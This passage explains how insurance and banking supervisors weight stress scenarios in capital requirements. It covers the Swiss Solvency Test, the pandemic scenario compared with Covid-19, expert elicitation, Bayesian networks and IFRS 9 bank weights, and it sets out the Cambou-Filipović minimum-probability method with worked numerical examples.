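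The later survey also shows that many insurers have moved to standard models. The number of Swiss insurers using an internal model for more than natural catastrophes fell from 61 in 2017 to 17 in 2024. So when FINMA decides whether a model reflects a scenario sufficiently, it is now mostly judging its own models.

### How much capital the scenarios add

Both surveys break target capital down by source. The figures below are averages that weight every company equally, before the deduction for diversification. Until 2024, target capital included the margin for the cost of holding capital in later years. The middle column removes this margin from the 2019 figures so that the two years are roughly comparable.

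| Type of insurer | Scenarios' share of target capital, 2019 | 2019 without the margin | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | 7% | about 8% | 7% |
| General (non-life) | 9% | about 10% | 7% |
| Health | 7% | about 9% | 1% |
| Reinsurance | 1% | about 1% | 4% |

These amounts are modest. For the average general insurer in 2024, insurance risk came to 69% of target capital and market risk to 55%, before diversification reduced the total. In the running example, a single scenario with a loss of 300 and a weight of 1% makes up 21% of the requirement. A 7% share would raise the requirement from 267 to only about 287.

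For the average Swiss insurer, errors in the weights probably matter little. Under the formula, doubling every weight can at most double what the scenarios add, so if they account for 7% of an insurer's required capital, the insurer would need at most about 7% more. A single scenario can still matter a great deal for an individual firm, such as a small accident insurer with one very large corporate client. The share is small partly because most of the listed scenarios describe losses that an insurer could absorb. The result would be very different for a scenario with a loss many times larger than everything else in the distribution.

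Between the two years, the share for health insurers fell almost to zero while the share for reinsurers rose. These changes are harder to interpret because new models, different scenarios and a slightly different group of companies could all have contributed.

### The pandemic scenario and Covid-19

The pandemic is the only scenario on the 2006 list with a weight as high as 1%, and something like it has since happened. The office took the medical assumptions from a 2003 study for the Swiss health ministry. In addition to the 42,000 deaths, 4.5 million people in Switzerland fall ill, 33,000 need hospital treatment and employees miss 12 million working days. The market assumptions come from a bank's research note and an economic study, both from early 2006. Shares in banks, insurers and oil companies lose 25%, pharmaceutical shares gain 25%, and companies with poor credit ratings pay four percentage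 points more to borrow.

Covid-19 killed far fewer people than this in Switzerland, roughly 10,000 in 2020. Most of them were old, whereas almost 60% of those who die in the scenario are under about 65. The ages of those who die can matter more to a life insurer than the number of deaths. The insurer usually has to pay a lump sum or a survivor's pension when a 40-year-old parent dies, but it stops making payments when an 85-year-old with an annuity dies.

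Share prices did collapse in February and March 2020, with airlines and tourism among the worst hit, but the main indices had largely recovered by December. The Swiss test compares an insurer's capital at the start of the year with its capital at the end, so it would have missed much of this drop. The scenario was also out of date on interest rates. Insurers could assume that Swiss rates would not fall below zero, but by 2020 rates had been negative for years.

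Covid-19 also led to insurance claims of kinds the scenario did not describe, from businesses that governments had closed and from organisers who had to cancel events. The office told insurers to include indirect effects on their business, but in 2006 they would have had to think of lockdowns themselves.

*Switzerland* (2025), the International Monetary Fund's assessment of Swiss insurance supervision, found that insurers had managed the effects of the pandemic and that their solvency had stayed well above the minimum. This is consistent with FINMA's surveys, in which the sector's combined SST ratio rose from 218% at the start of 2019 to 270% at the start of 2023. A sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 probably explains part of the improvement, so these figures do not measure the pandemic's effect on solvency, but they make lasting damage to the sector as a whole unlikely.

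All of this concerns the loss in the scenario. Whether 1% was a good weight is a separate question, and a single pandemic says surprisingly little about it. Suppose that in 2006 someone was undecided between annual probabilities of 0.2%, 1% and 3%. These imply the following chances for the 20 years from 2006 to 2025:

| Annual probability | At least one pandemic in 20 years | None in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
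| 0.2% | 4% | 96% |
| 1% | 18% | 82% |
| 3% | 46% | 54% |

If Covid-19 counts as the event in the scenario, it favours 3% over 1% by a factor of 2.5, and 1% over 0.2% by a factor of almost five. That is useful evidence, but someone with good reasons to believe 1% could still believe it. If Covid-19 does not count, because it killed about a quarter as many people as the scenario assumes, then the twenty years contain no such pandemic. That favours 0.2% over 3% by a factor of less than two and hardly distinguishes 0.2% from 1%.

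So the same pandemic can suggest that the weight was too low or, much more weakly, that it was too high, depending on how severe a pandemic must be to count. The 2006 document never specified this. Its short history of influenza lists three pandemics in the twentieth century, which would suggest a weight of about 3%, but only the 1918 pandemic killed tens of millions, and counting that one alone gives 1%.

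Selection also plays a part, since people ask whether the pandemic scenario's weight was right because a pandemic happened, and few have checked the weight of others, such as the works outing scenario. Even if every weight on the list had been exactly right, a non-life insurer would have had a 58% chance of seeing at least one of its scenarios in those 20 years.

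## Where scenario probabilities come from

It is hard to settle whether Covid-19 was the pandemic in the Swiss scenario because the scenario describes one specific course of events. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to happen, until its probability is practically zero. A weight of 1% can only refer to a broader class of events, such as any pandemic that, within a year, costs the insurer at least as much as the one described.

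### How broad the class is

Two people can agree on how often bad events happen and still give a scenario different weights. Suppose that events of some kind cost the example insurer 300 or more in 1% of years, and that this probability halves each time the loss doubles. The weight of a scenario with a loss of 300 then depends on which events it represents:

| Events the scenario represents | Weight | 99% ES with a loss of 300 |
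|---|---|---|
| only the exact story | practically 0 | 267 |
| losses between 300 and 600 | 0.5% | 305 |
| losses of 300 or more | 1% | 337 |
| losses of 150 or more | 2% | 383 |

Most people probably have "losses of 300 or more" in mind, but this combines the probability of the whole class with its smallest loss. Under the halving rule, half of these events cost at least 600 and a quarter cost at least 1,200. The insurer could instead use three scenarios: a loss of 300 with a weight of 0.5%, a loss of 600 with 0.25% and a loss of 1,200 with 0.25%. The weights still add to 1%, but the ES rises from 337 to about 623.

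The class of events also has to be defined for a particular insurer, because a crash on a company outing somewhere in Switzerland is much more likely than one involving a client of that insurer. An insurer with 2,000 corporate clients should expect more such crashes than one with 50, but the Swiss list gave the scenario a weight of 0.5% for both.

### Decree

The quickest way to get a scenario's probability is for the supervisor to choose it. In 2006 the Swiss Federal Office of Private Insurance listed its scenario probabilities without deriving them. It gave nine of the scenarios exactly 0.5% each. Setting probabilities this way treats all firms alike and lets them proceed with the calculation.

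A supervisor can also start from the capital it wants and choose the weight that produces it. The weight then reflects a decision about capital, so evidence about the event cannot show it to be wrong. This may be sensible policy, but the weight looks like an estimate, and people who see it later may mistake it for one.

### Past frequency

Where there is a long record, a supervisor can estimate a scenario's probability by counting past events, but the range of plausible values may still be wide. The twentieth century had three influenza pandemics, which is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any annual probability from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

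For the worst scenarios the count is usually zero, which does not make the probability zero. It does give an upper limit. If an event has an annual probability of p and the years are independent, the chance of n years without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p at which such a quiet record would have a chance of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. The upper limit is about 3% after 100 quiet years, 1% after 300, and 0.5%, the most common weight on the Swiss list, after 600.

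The rule sets only an upper limit on the probability. After a century without the event, it allows any probability from 0 to 3% for a scenario with a loss of 1,000, and therefore any ES from 267 to 1,109. Choosing a single probability requires an assumption that does not come from the record. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating all probabilities as equally plausible, gives 1/(n + 2) after n years without the event, or about 1% after 100 years. Another standard starting assumption, proposed by the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives about 0.5%. The ES is about 990 with Laplace's rule and 640 with Jeffreys's assumption.

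Pooling data from similar sources lengthens the record. A hundred chemical plants observed for ten years provide 1,000 plant-years, and if none of them explodes, the upper limit on the chance of an explosion is about 0.3% per plant per year. This only helps if the plants are similar and their accidents are unrelated. The limit is also for a single plant, so an insurer that covers 20 of them still has an upper limit of about 6% a year. Pandemics and worldwide financial crises affect the whole world at once, so there are hardly any separate records to pool.

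Old records can also mislead because risks change. The office accepted the phrase "century event" only for risks that stay the same for 100 years. It thought this was true of meteorite impacts, but not of neck injuries in traffic accidents or of avalanche damage, which increases as people build more houses in the mountains.

### Expert judgment

When there are too few past events to estimate a probability by counting, analysts can ask experts instead. Colson and Cooke (2018) point out in *Expert Elicitation* that experts' answers are hard to check, because analysts ask experts when other data do not exist. Roger Cooke's method, the classical model, addresses this by adding calibration questions from the experts' own field. The analyst either knows the answers to these questions or will soon find them out.

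*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food-borne illness at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In the study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. Each expert gave a middle estimate, a low figure they thought the true number had a 5% chance of falling below, and a high figure they thought it had a 5% chance of exceeding. The true number was 200.

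The analyst scores each expert in two ways:

- Statistical accuracy measures whether the true answers fall inside and outside the expert's ranges about as often as they should. With ten questions, about one answer should fall outside. The score is the probability of a mismatch at least as bad as the observed one if the expert's stated probabilities were right. An expert whose ranges miss five of the ten answers scores 0.014 at most.
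- Informativeness measures how narrow the ranges are. Without it, an expert could do well by giving enormous ranges.

The expert's weight, which is unrelated to the scenario weights, is proportional to the product of the two scores. The analyst can give zero weight to experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off. The analyst then takes the weighted average of the experts' probabilities on the questions that matter.

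Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies conducted since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions drawn from the experts' own fields. About three-quarters of the experts gave probabilities so inaccurate that a standard statistical test would reject them at the 5% level.

Weighting by performance seems to help. Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions and tested the combined answers on the rest. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of such a one-sided result would be about one in five million. The benefit came from narrower ranges, while average statistical accuracy on the held-out questions was a little lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights.

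To test whether the differences in accuracy between experts were only chance, Cooke and colleagues randomly swapped answers between the members of each panel 1,000 times. If they were, the average accuracy of the real panel should exceed that of 95% of its scrambled versions in about two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. This evidence comes from the method's inventor and his collaborators, but they have made the data public.

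The weights for any one panel can still be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues concluded that their tests support the method in general but not any specific combination of experts.

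A larger problem for capital rules is that these tests do not cover probabilities as low as those that scenarios need. Someone who estimates beef contamination well may be no better than a colleague at telling a 1-in-200-year event from a 1-in-2,000-year event. Checking this would take something like 100 unrelated scenarios observed for ten years. If each has an annual probability of 0.5%, about five should happen, and if each has 0.05%, there is a roughly even chance that none will. A supervisor could conceivably run such a test on a large collection of scenarios, but it would provide little evidence about any single one.

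The result also depends on how the experts' probabilities are averaged. If one expert gives a scenario 0.1% and another gives it 3%, the ordinary average is 1.55%, while the geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is 0.55%. With a loss of 1,000, the ES is 1,058 using the ordinary average and 682 using the geometric mean. Cooke's method uses the ordinary average, so a single heavily weighted expert who gives a high probability can largely determine the result.

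### Breaking the event into steps

Most people find it hard to say how likely it is that an insurer loses much of its reinsurance. It may be easier to estimate how often reinsurers as a group get into difficulty, and then how likely they are to default once that has happened. The Swiss scenario for the default of reinsurers did this, which is why its weight varied between insurers:

weight = 10% × average default probability after the downgrade

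The 10% is the annual probability that rating agencies downgrade reinsurers across the market. The average covers the insurer's own reinsurers, each weighted by the premiums the insurer pays it plus the money it already owes the insurer. The office supplied a table of default probabilities by credit rating, such as 0.34% for BBB, 1.16% for BB and 9.31% for B on S&P's scale.

Suppose that after the downgrade, 70% of the example insurer's business is with BBB reinsurers and 30% with BB reinsurers. The average default probability is 0.7 × 0.34% + 0.3 × 1.16%, or about 0.59%. Multiplying this by the 10% gives a weight of 0.059%, or about once in 1,700 years. If all the reinsurers fell to B instead, the weight would be 0.93%, or about once in 107 years. The weight therefore depends heavily on how far ratings fall. It also depends on the 10%, which is itself set by decree.

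The formula also combines the average probability that a single reinsurer defaults with a loss that assumes the insurer loses half of its reinsurance at once. Twenty reinsurers with a default probability of 0.6% each would almost never default together unless the defaults had a common cause. The formula in effect treats the average loss from separate defaults as the result of one rare event, which is a cautious simplification.

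The other shortcut, leaving the probability of the insurance claim out of the weight, is harder to defend. The scenario assumes that a large claim hits the insurer in the same year, and much of the loss can come from the reinsured part of that claim. Leaving out the claim's probability is reasonable if one huge catastrophe causes the claim and also ruins the reinsurers. If the claim were unrelated and came once in 100 years, the combined event would need a weight 100 times smaller.

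Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps also has general weaknesses. If three estimates are each too low by a factor of two, their product is too low by a factor of eight. A chain of steps covers only one route to the loss, so calculating the total probability requires adding the other routes. Each step's probability must also be conditional on the steps before it. A share crash may be many times more likely in a pandemic year than in an ordinary year, and using the ordinary-year probability would then make the scenario look far too unlikely.

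### Rebonato's causal networks

Riccardo Rebonato, a specialist in financial risk, turned this kind of decomposition into a general method in his book *Coherent Stress Testing*. *A Bayesian Approach to Stress Testing and Scenario Analysis* (Rebonato, 2010) combines people's own probability estimates with a Bayesian network, which is a simple diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link.

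Take three events: a pandemic, a share crash, and a wave of customers cancelling their policies. A risk manager draws an arrow from the pandemic to the crash and another from the crash to the cancellations, then estimates five probabilities:

| Event | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | none | 1% |
| Share crash | pandemic | 40% |
| Share crash | no pandemic | 3% |
| Cancellations | share crash | 20% |
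| Cancellations | no share crash | 1% |

The probability of all three in one year is 1% × 40% × 20% = 0.08%, or once in 1,250 years. The table also implies overall probabilities of about 3.4% for a share crash and 1.6% for a wave of cancellations. If the events were independent, the probability of all three would be 1% × 3.4% × 1.6%, or about once in 180,000 years.

The diagram also reduces the number of questions. A complete description of ten yes-or-no events needs 1,023 probabilities, too many for anyone to estimate sensibly. If each event has at most two direct causes, 40 are enough.

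"Coherent" means that the probabilities must not contradict each other. If pandemics have an annual probability of 1% and cause a share crash 40% of the time, pandemics alone produce crashes in 0.4% of years, so the risk manager cannot put the overall probability of a crash at 0.3%. A network exposes contradictions like this, but coherent estimates can still be badly wrong.

Rebonato (2015) argued that people naturally think in terms of causes, and that a model built only on correlations wastes what they know about how the world works. He also valued seeing how far the results depend on the assumptions. In the example, raising the chance of a crash in a pandemic from 40% to 80% doubles the probability of the combined scenario to 0.16%. Two people who disagree about that probability can compare their assumptions to find out whether they differ about pandemics, markets or customers.

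They may also disagree about which arrows belong in the diagram. In the example, a pandemic affects cancellations only through share prices. But customers may hold on to their life insurance when people around them are dying, and then the diagram needs an arrow directly from the pandemic to cancellations, and more probabilities.

Insurers could connect such a network to existing capital rules. In *Bringing together stress testing and capital models*, a Bank of England staff blog article, Georgescu and Sales (2015) built a network for share prices, property and credit spreads (the extra interest that risky borrowers pay). They used the correlations in the Solvency II standard formula and assumed that the risks follow a joint normal distribution, whereas Rebonato's risk manager has to supply the probabilities herself.

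Building the network on the model's correlations reduces guesswork, but it again assumes a normal distribution. The standard formula sets the correlation between shares and property at 0.75. Under a joint normal distribution, if share prices have a 1-in-200-year fall or worse, the probability that property has an equally rare fall or worse is about 28%. An expert who thinks that property nearly always follows shares down in a severe crisis would give a much higher figure. Supervisors turned to scenarios partly because they doubted the models in such extreme years, and a network built on the model's correlations cannot remove that doubt.

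### Terrorism models

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, firms that modelled hurricanes and earthquakes for insurers began to offer terrorism models. These models calculate damage in a fairly similar way, for example from a truck bomb at each of thousands of possible targets. For the probabilities, the modellers rely heavily on experts, including former intelligence and police officials. They ask how many attacks to expect, which weapons the attackers would use and which targets they would prefer.

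This separates the overall frequency of attacks from the choice of target, whereas the Swiss list used 0.5% whichever target an insurer chose. Suppose experts accept 0.5% in total, but judge the stadium three times as likely a target as the chemical plant, and the plant twice as likely as the works bus. The stadium gets a weight of 0.33%, the plant 0.11% and the bus 0.06%. Because all three count towards the requirement, an insurer can no longer reduce it by choosing a target where its losses would be small.

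Experts can probably rank targets better than they can estimate the total number of attacks, because large attacks are rare and the groups behind them come and go. Experts who have read the same intelligence reports may also err in the same direction, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

Unlike hurricanes, terrorists also respond to defences. If the police guard the stadium, attackers may choose the plant instead, and the old probabilities become wrong for both. An insurer can avoid relying on the probabilities by using the model only to find places where it covers too many people or buildings close together, but the model is then once again a set of scenarios without probabilities.

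### Weights in bank accounts

Banks attach probabilities to scenarios every quarter, and many publish them. The accounting standard IFRS 9 requires a bank to make provisions for loans that may go bad. The bank estimates its losses in several economic scenarios and averages them, weighting each by the scenario's probability.

HSBC's *Interim Report 2026* uses four scenarios to calculate provisions. The table shows the weights for most of HSBC's main markets and what the provisions would be if the bank gave each scenario in turn a weight of 100%. These amounts leave out business loans already in default.

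| Scenario | Weight, December 2025 | Weight, June 2026 | Provisions at 100% weight, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upside | 10% | 5% | $4.0 billion |
| Central | 75% | 75% | $4.5 billion |
| Downside | 10% | 15% | $5.5 billion |
| Downside 2 | 5% | 5% | $10.0 billion |

HSBC reported provisions of $4.8 billion. To set the scenario weights behind that figure, the bank starts from the spread of published economic forecasts, and managers can then change the weights if they think the forecasts are out of date or miss some of the risk. In early 2026, during a war in the Middle East, they added a fifth scenario with a weight of 30% and cut the central scenario from 75% to 50%. By the end of June they had dropped the fifth scenario and returned the central one to 75%.

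Moderate changes in the weights have little effect on total provisions. Doubling the weight of Downside 2 to 10%, at the expense of the central scenario, would add roughly $0.3 billion, or about 6%. The effect is small because provisions are an average over all outcomes. A capital requirement based on the worst 1% of outcomes would concentrate on the bad ones, so it might not be as stable.

HSBC made its severe scenario, Downside 2, harsher between December and June but kept its weight at 5%. The largest fall in British house prices went from 24% to 34%, and the fall in British economic output went from 5.3% to 8.4%. Provisions at a 100% weight rose from about $8.1 billion to $10.0 billion, although HSBC warns that the two versions reflect different risks. The outlook had worsened, so both versions may have deserved 5% at the time. But HSBC describes the scenario as its view of the tail of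 the distribution, so it seems more likely that the bank reserves 5% for very bad outcomes and rewrites the scenario to match.

Another large international bank simulates 50 versions of the economy, based on how economies have varied since 1990, and gives each a weight of 2%. In June 2026 these simulations added only about $28 million to the provisions under its central forecast. Its managers added $149 million more, based mainly on three separate scenarios to which they assigned their own weights: 40% for the central forecast, 30% for a prolonged conflict in the Middle East and 30% for a severe stress scenario in which oil peaks at $150 a barrel. Six months earlier they had given the severe stress scenario 15%.

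HSBC gave a combined weight of 20% to its two downside scenarios, in which oil peaks at about $135 and $170. A second bank, looking at the same war, gave its adverse scenarios a combined weight of 60%. The comparison is rough, because the scenarios differ in other ways and the second bank uses its 40/30/30 split only to decide how much to add to the simulated result.

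## Adjusting a model only where it gives a scenario too little probability

The Swiss formula adds each scenario at its full assigned probability, even if the firm's model already contains similar events. It does this whether the probability comes from decree, counting or experts. In 2013 Cambou and Filipović proposed treating the probability as a minimum instead. The supervisor names an event and the lowest probability it will accept for that event. If a firm's model gives the event a lower probability, the firm raises it to the minimum and changes its other probabilities as little as possible. Otherwise the firm leaves its model unchanged.

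The final version appeared in a journal as *Model Uncertainty and Scenario Aggregation* (Cambou and Filipović, 2017). Cambou's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Capital Calculation in Insurance* (2016), includes the article with its proofs and numerical results.

### Events with a minimum probability

In this method an event is a set of outcomes, such as "share prices fall by at least 30%", so the supervisor has to state how broad the event is. The Swiss formula does not specify this.

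Let P stand for the firm's own probabilities, S₁ to Sₘ for the events and c₁ to cₘ for their minimum probabilities. (Here c is a probability, not a loss as in the Swiss formula.) The firm considers every set of probabilities Q that satisfies

Q(Sᵢ) ≥ cᵢ for every event i

and adopts the one nearest to P.

Cambou and Filipović arrived at this by treating a stress test as a statistical test of the model. The supervisor picks a possible event and calculates how much the firm would lose. If the probability of a loss at least that large is below, say, 1% under the model, the supervisor rejects the model, much as a scientist rejects a hypothesis that makes the data too unlikely.

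Cambou proves that if an event has a probability of at least 1%, the 99% ES is at least as large as the average loss in that event. A supervisor who sets the event's minimum probability at the tail level, here 1%, therefore requires the firm to hold enough capital to cover that average loss, however likely the event really is.

### The nearest probabilities

"Nearest" needs a measure of distance between two sets of probabilities. The usual choice is relative entropy:

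D(Q, P) = q₁ ln(q₁/p₁) + … + qₙ ln(qₙ/pₙ)

Here pⱼ is the old probability of outcome j and qⱼ is the new one. The formula takes the logarithm of the factor by which each probability changes and averages these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities. The result is zero if nothing changes and positive otherwise.

The example insurer's model gives a loss of at least 300 a probability of 0.135%. If the supervisor requires 0.5%, the nearest solution multiplies every probability inside the event by 0.5 ÷ 0.135, or about 3.7, and every probability outside it by 0.995 ÷ 0.99865, or about 0.996. The relative entropy is then

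0.005 × ln(3.704) + 0.995 × ln(0.9963) ≈ 0.0029.

The insurer could also reach 0.5% by giving most of the extra probability to the worst losses. Suppose it split the event into a milder and a more severe half, equally likely under the model, and gave them 0.05% and 0.45%. The relative entropy would rise to 0.0047. The supervisor has said only that the model gives the event too little probability, so the method does not change the relative probabilities of outcomes within the event.

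The figure of 0.0029 also shows how hard it would be to tell from data which probabilities are right. If the new ones were right, it would take roughly 1,000 years of results, on average, for the evidence to favour them over the old ones by 20 to 1.

### The example insurer

Of 10,000 simulated years, 13 or 14 have a loss of at least 300. After the adjustment, each counts as 3.7 years, so they make up 50 of the worst 100 years, with an average loss of 328.3. The other 50 are years with losses below 300, which average 268.8. The ES is 0.5 × 328.3 + 0.5 × 268.8, or about 299, up from 267 before the adjustment.

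A more cautious insurer with a standard deviation of 120 already gives the event a probability of 0.62%, so its ES stays at 320. The Swiss formula, with a loss of 300 and a weight of 0.5%, would raise this insurer's ES to 347.

The next table returns to the standard deviation of 100.

| Probability set by the supervisor | ES with a minimum for losses of at least 300 | ES with the Swiss formula and a loss of 300 |
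|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 267 | 275 |
| 0.5% | 299 | 305 |
| 1% | 328 | 337 |
| 2% | 347 | 383 |

A minimum of 0.1% has no effect, because the model's probability is already higher. Disagreement over whether the event comes once in 1,000 years or once in 10,000 therefore makes no difference to this insurer's capital.

The method also avoids double counting. If the insurer's model already gives a 1% probability to an event with a loss of 300, setting a minimum probability of 1% for that event leaves the ES at 337, whereas the Swiss formula raises it to 385.

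The gap at 2% has a different cause. Under the bell curve, most years that lose at least 300 lose only a little more, and about one in 43 loses more than 400. In the Swiss formula, ordinary variation spreads the losses in scenario years widely, and about one in six of those years loses more than 400.

Rescaling doesn't correct a model whose extreme losses within the event are too mild. After the adjustment, a loss of at least 500 comes once in about 940,000 years instead of once in 3.5 million, which is still too rare if the supervisor fears a pandemic with that loss. The supervisor could add a second minimum probability of 0.1% for losses of at least 500, which would raise the ES from 299 to about 318, but it would then have to judge another probability.

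### Several events at once

If the events do not overlap, the solution is still simple. The new probability of each event is the larger of two numbers:

qᵢ = max(cᵢ, μ × pᵢ)

The factor μ makes the probabilities add up to 100%. It is the same for all events, including "none of the above", whose minimum is zero.

Suppose a model gives a pandemic a probability of 0.2% and a market crash 2%, while the supervisor requires at least 1% and 0.5%. The firm raises the pandemic to 1%. The total probability of everything else must then fall from 99.8% to 99%, so the firm multiplies those probabilities by μ, which is about 0.992. The crash falls to 1.98%, which is well above its minimum. If the model had given the crash only 0.501%, this scaling would have taken it below 0.5%, so the firm would hold it at 0.5% and recalculate μ for the remaining years.

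When events don't overlap, relative entropy and the other standard measures of distance that Cambou and Filipović considered all give this same solution. When events overlap, a computer has to find the solution, and different measures can give different answers, so choosing a measure involves a small judgment.

The supervisor can also replace the firm's probabilities with its own by setting minimums for more events. For example, minimums of 1% for a pandemic and 99% for no pandemic fix the probability of a pandemic at exactly 1%. Cambou shows that the firm's probabilities approach the supervisor's as the supervisor divides the possible outcomes more finely and sets minimums for each in this way. He and Filipović saw this as an advantage because the supervisor can choose how much of the firm's model to keep. But a long list of minimums would leave little reason to have an internal model.

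### The two case studies

The first case study stress-tests a normally distributed loss with a mean of 0 and a variance of 3. The model's 99% ES is 4.62. A loss of at least 5.35 has a probability of 0.1%, and raising that probability to 1% increases the ES to 5.88. The Swiss formula, with a weight of 1% and the average loss in the event, gives 6.27. Losses of at least 4.03 already have a probability of 1%, so the adjustment leaves the ES at 4.62, while the Swiss formula raises it to 5.50.

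The new method can also be stricter than the Swiss formula. Requiring a probability of at least 1% for losses of 5.35 or more gives a 99% VaR of 5.35, compared with 4.80 under the Swiss formula. That formula gives such losses a probability below 1%, because good results elsewhere bring the loss below 5.35 in more than a third of its scenario years.

Cambou and Filipović conceded that this example does not quite fit their regulatory purpose, because it defines the event by the insurer's own loss. A supervisor that wants to treat firms equally needs events that mean the same for every firm, such as a fall in share prices. The event "a loss of at least 300" in the running example has the same problem.

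The second case study uses the imaginary insurer with reinsured catastrophe losses, for which the Swiss formula raised capital because of a harmless fall in interest rates. It adds a dangerous scenario in which interest rates rise and catastrophe losses are high. The model gives the harmless scenario 2.3% and the dangerous one 1.2%. The thesis reports the following 99% ES, starting from 4.33:

| Scenario set to 4% | Minimum-divergence adjustment | Swiss formula |
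|---|---|---|
| Fall in interest rates | 4.30 | 4.62 |
| Higher interest rates and catastrophe losses | 4.67 | 5.61 |
| Both | 4.66 | 5.66 |

Raising a scenario's probability can reduce the capital an insurer must hold, because the extra probability has to come from all other years, including the insurer's worst ones. The reduction here is under 1%. It makes sense if the supervisor believes that interest rates fall more often than the model implies, but it would be unwelcome if the supervisor only wanted insurers to be more careful.

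Both case studies use simple distributions that the method's inventors chose. They show how the two methods differ, but not how much capital real insurers would save or add.

### Entropy pooling

*Fully Flexible Views* (Meucci, 2010) describes a more general version of the idea, called entropy pooling, for portfolio managers. A manager starts with a market model and adds "views", such as that one share will do better than another, that two markets will move together more closely than before, or that an event has at least a certain probability. Entropy pooling then finds the probabilities that satisfy these views and have the smallest relative entropy with respect to the original model.

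The reasoning behind this goes back to the physicist E. T. Jaynes. *Incorporating fat tails in financial models using entropic divergence measures* (2012) explains that he recommended choosing the distribution that fits the available information and assumes least about what is missing. When a model already exists, the corresponding choice is the distribution that fits the information and departs least from the model.

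Different views lead to different adjustments. *Incorporating Views on Marginal Distributions in the Calibration of Risk Models* (2014) notes that views on averages lead to exponential weights, which change gradually from one outcome to the next. If the example insurer's average loss is required to be 10 instead of 0, a year with a loss of 300 gets a weight of 1.34 and a year with a profit of 300 gets a weight of 0.74. The whole bell curve moves by 10, and the ES rises from 267 to 277. A minimum probability instead makes the weights jump at the edge of the event, so a year with a loss of 301 gets a weight of 3.7 and a year with a loss of 299 gets slightly less than 1.

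Meucci's method also avoids the need to revalue complicated contracts, because it keeps the simulated years and changes only their probabilities. The minimum-divergence adjustment does the same, which gives it an important advantage over the Swiss formula. For example, if an insurer owns options that cover any fall in share prices beyond 20%, its simulated crash years already include the payout, and rescaling the probabilities of those years doesn't change it.

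Entropy pooling lets the manager set a level of confidence in the new probabilities, which the supervisor's version does not. With a confidence of 50%, the manager takes the average of the old and new probabilities. In the running example, this would give the event a probability of about 0.32%, below the required 0.5%, so a strict minimum rules out this averaging. When there are several experts, Meucci suggests averaging their adjusted models and giving more weight to experts with better track records, which resembles Cooke's performance weights.

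Meucci also applies the confidence level to market crashes. A manager describes a crash with lower returns, larger swings and higher correlations, and gives it a small probability. The result is a weighted scenario much like the Swiss one, except that a crash year can also make everything else more uncertain. The manager still has to supply the crash's probability and details.

### Searching for the worst case

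In *Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (2013), Thomas Breuer and Imre Csiszár fix a maximum distance k from the model and look for the probabilities within it that give the highest expected loss. This reverses the approach of naming an event and looking for the probabilities nearest to the model. The result shows how high the expected loss could be if the model were wrong by that much.

For the example insurer, a distance of 0.0029 allows an expected loss of at most

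100 × √(2 × 0.0029) ≈ 7.6.

The worst case moves the whole bell curve by 7.6 and raises the expected shortfall (ES) to about 274. The minimum adjustment for losses of at least 300 is just as far from the original model, but it raises the average loss by only 1.2 and the ES by 32. A supervisor would therefore learn little about the worst 1% of years by searching for the worst average, and one concerned with the tail would have to search for the worst ES instead.

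This approach doesn't require anyone to give a probability for any event, but someone still has to choose k, and Breuer and Csiszár say this is done by hand. Many people have an opinion on how often pandemics occur, but few have one on whether a model might be wrong by 0.003 or 0.03. Breuer and Csiszár also point out that the formal arguments for relative entropy concern drawing conclusions from limited information, and that no equivalent argument singles it out for measuring risk.

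A worst case can still help a firm find its weak points. *Almost Worst Case Distributions in Multiple Priors Models* (Csiszár and Breuer, 2015) proves that distributions almost as bad as the worst one tend to resemble each other, and suggests that firms could use this to choose hedges.

More recent work searches for scenarios within the model itself. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) starts with a large loss and looks for the most likely ways it could arise. Suppose the example insurer's loss came from two independent sources with standard deviations of 80 and 60. The most likely way to lose 300 is to lose 192 from the first and 108 from the second. This method can reveal a combination that no committee would have thought of. However, it uses the model's own probabilities to measure plausibility, so it cannot find a danger that the model omits.

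### Events the model leaves out

The minimum-divergence adjustment also fails when the model gives an event a probability of zero, because no factor can raise zero to 0.5%. Cambou concludes that the supervisor should reject such a model and have the firm repair it so that it gives the event a positive probability.

In simulations, this problem affects rare events as well as impossible ones. Under the bell curve, a simulation of 10,000 years will almost certainly contain no loss of at least 500. Ten million years would contain about three such losses. Raising the event's probability to 0.5% would then make half of the ES depend on those three random results.

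Breuer and Csiszár did not consider this a serious obstacle in practice, since one can add distributions that closely resemble those already allowed. Adding them resolves a technical worry about smooth and stepped curves, but it does not help an insurer whose model leaves out pandemics entirely.

The thesis presents a fallback that places the missing probability on a single chosen outcome within the event, so the capital figure depends on which outcome is chosen. If losses of at least 300 must have a probability of at least 1%, the example insurer's ES is 304 when the chosen outcome is a loss of 300 and 910 when it is a loss of 1,000. The thesis describes this arbitrariness as a drawback for supervisors.

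The Swiss formula is better suited to risks that the model omits, because it includes its own loss figure. It seems sensible to use it for those risks and to use minimum probabilities for risks that the model contains but may underestimate.

### Losses and probabilities still taken on trust

Cambou and Filipović assume that the supervisor trusts the firm's calculation of its loss in each outcome. They argue that common rules for these calculations would be harder to design, since the losses depend on each firm's business and on accounting standards. But the adjustment can fail if the firm underestimates its losses. Suppose a model contains very rare pandemics that cost the insurer 50 on average, when the true figure is 300. Raising their probability to 1% would add only about 1 to the ES, instead of about 70, so the firm would meet the supervisor's minimum and still be almost unprotected.

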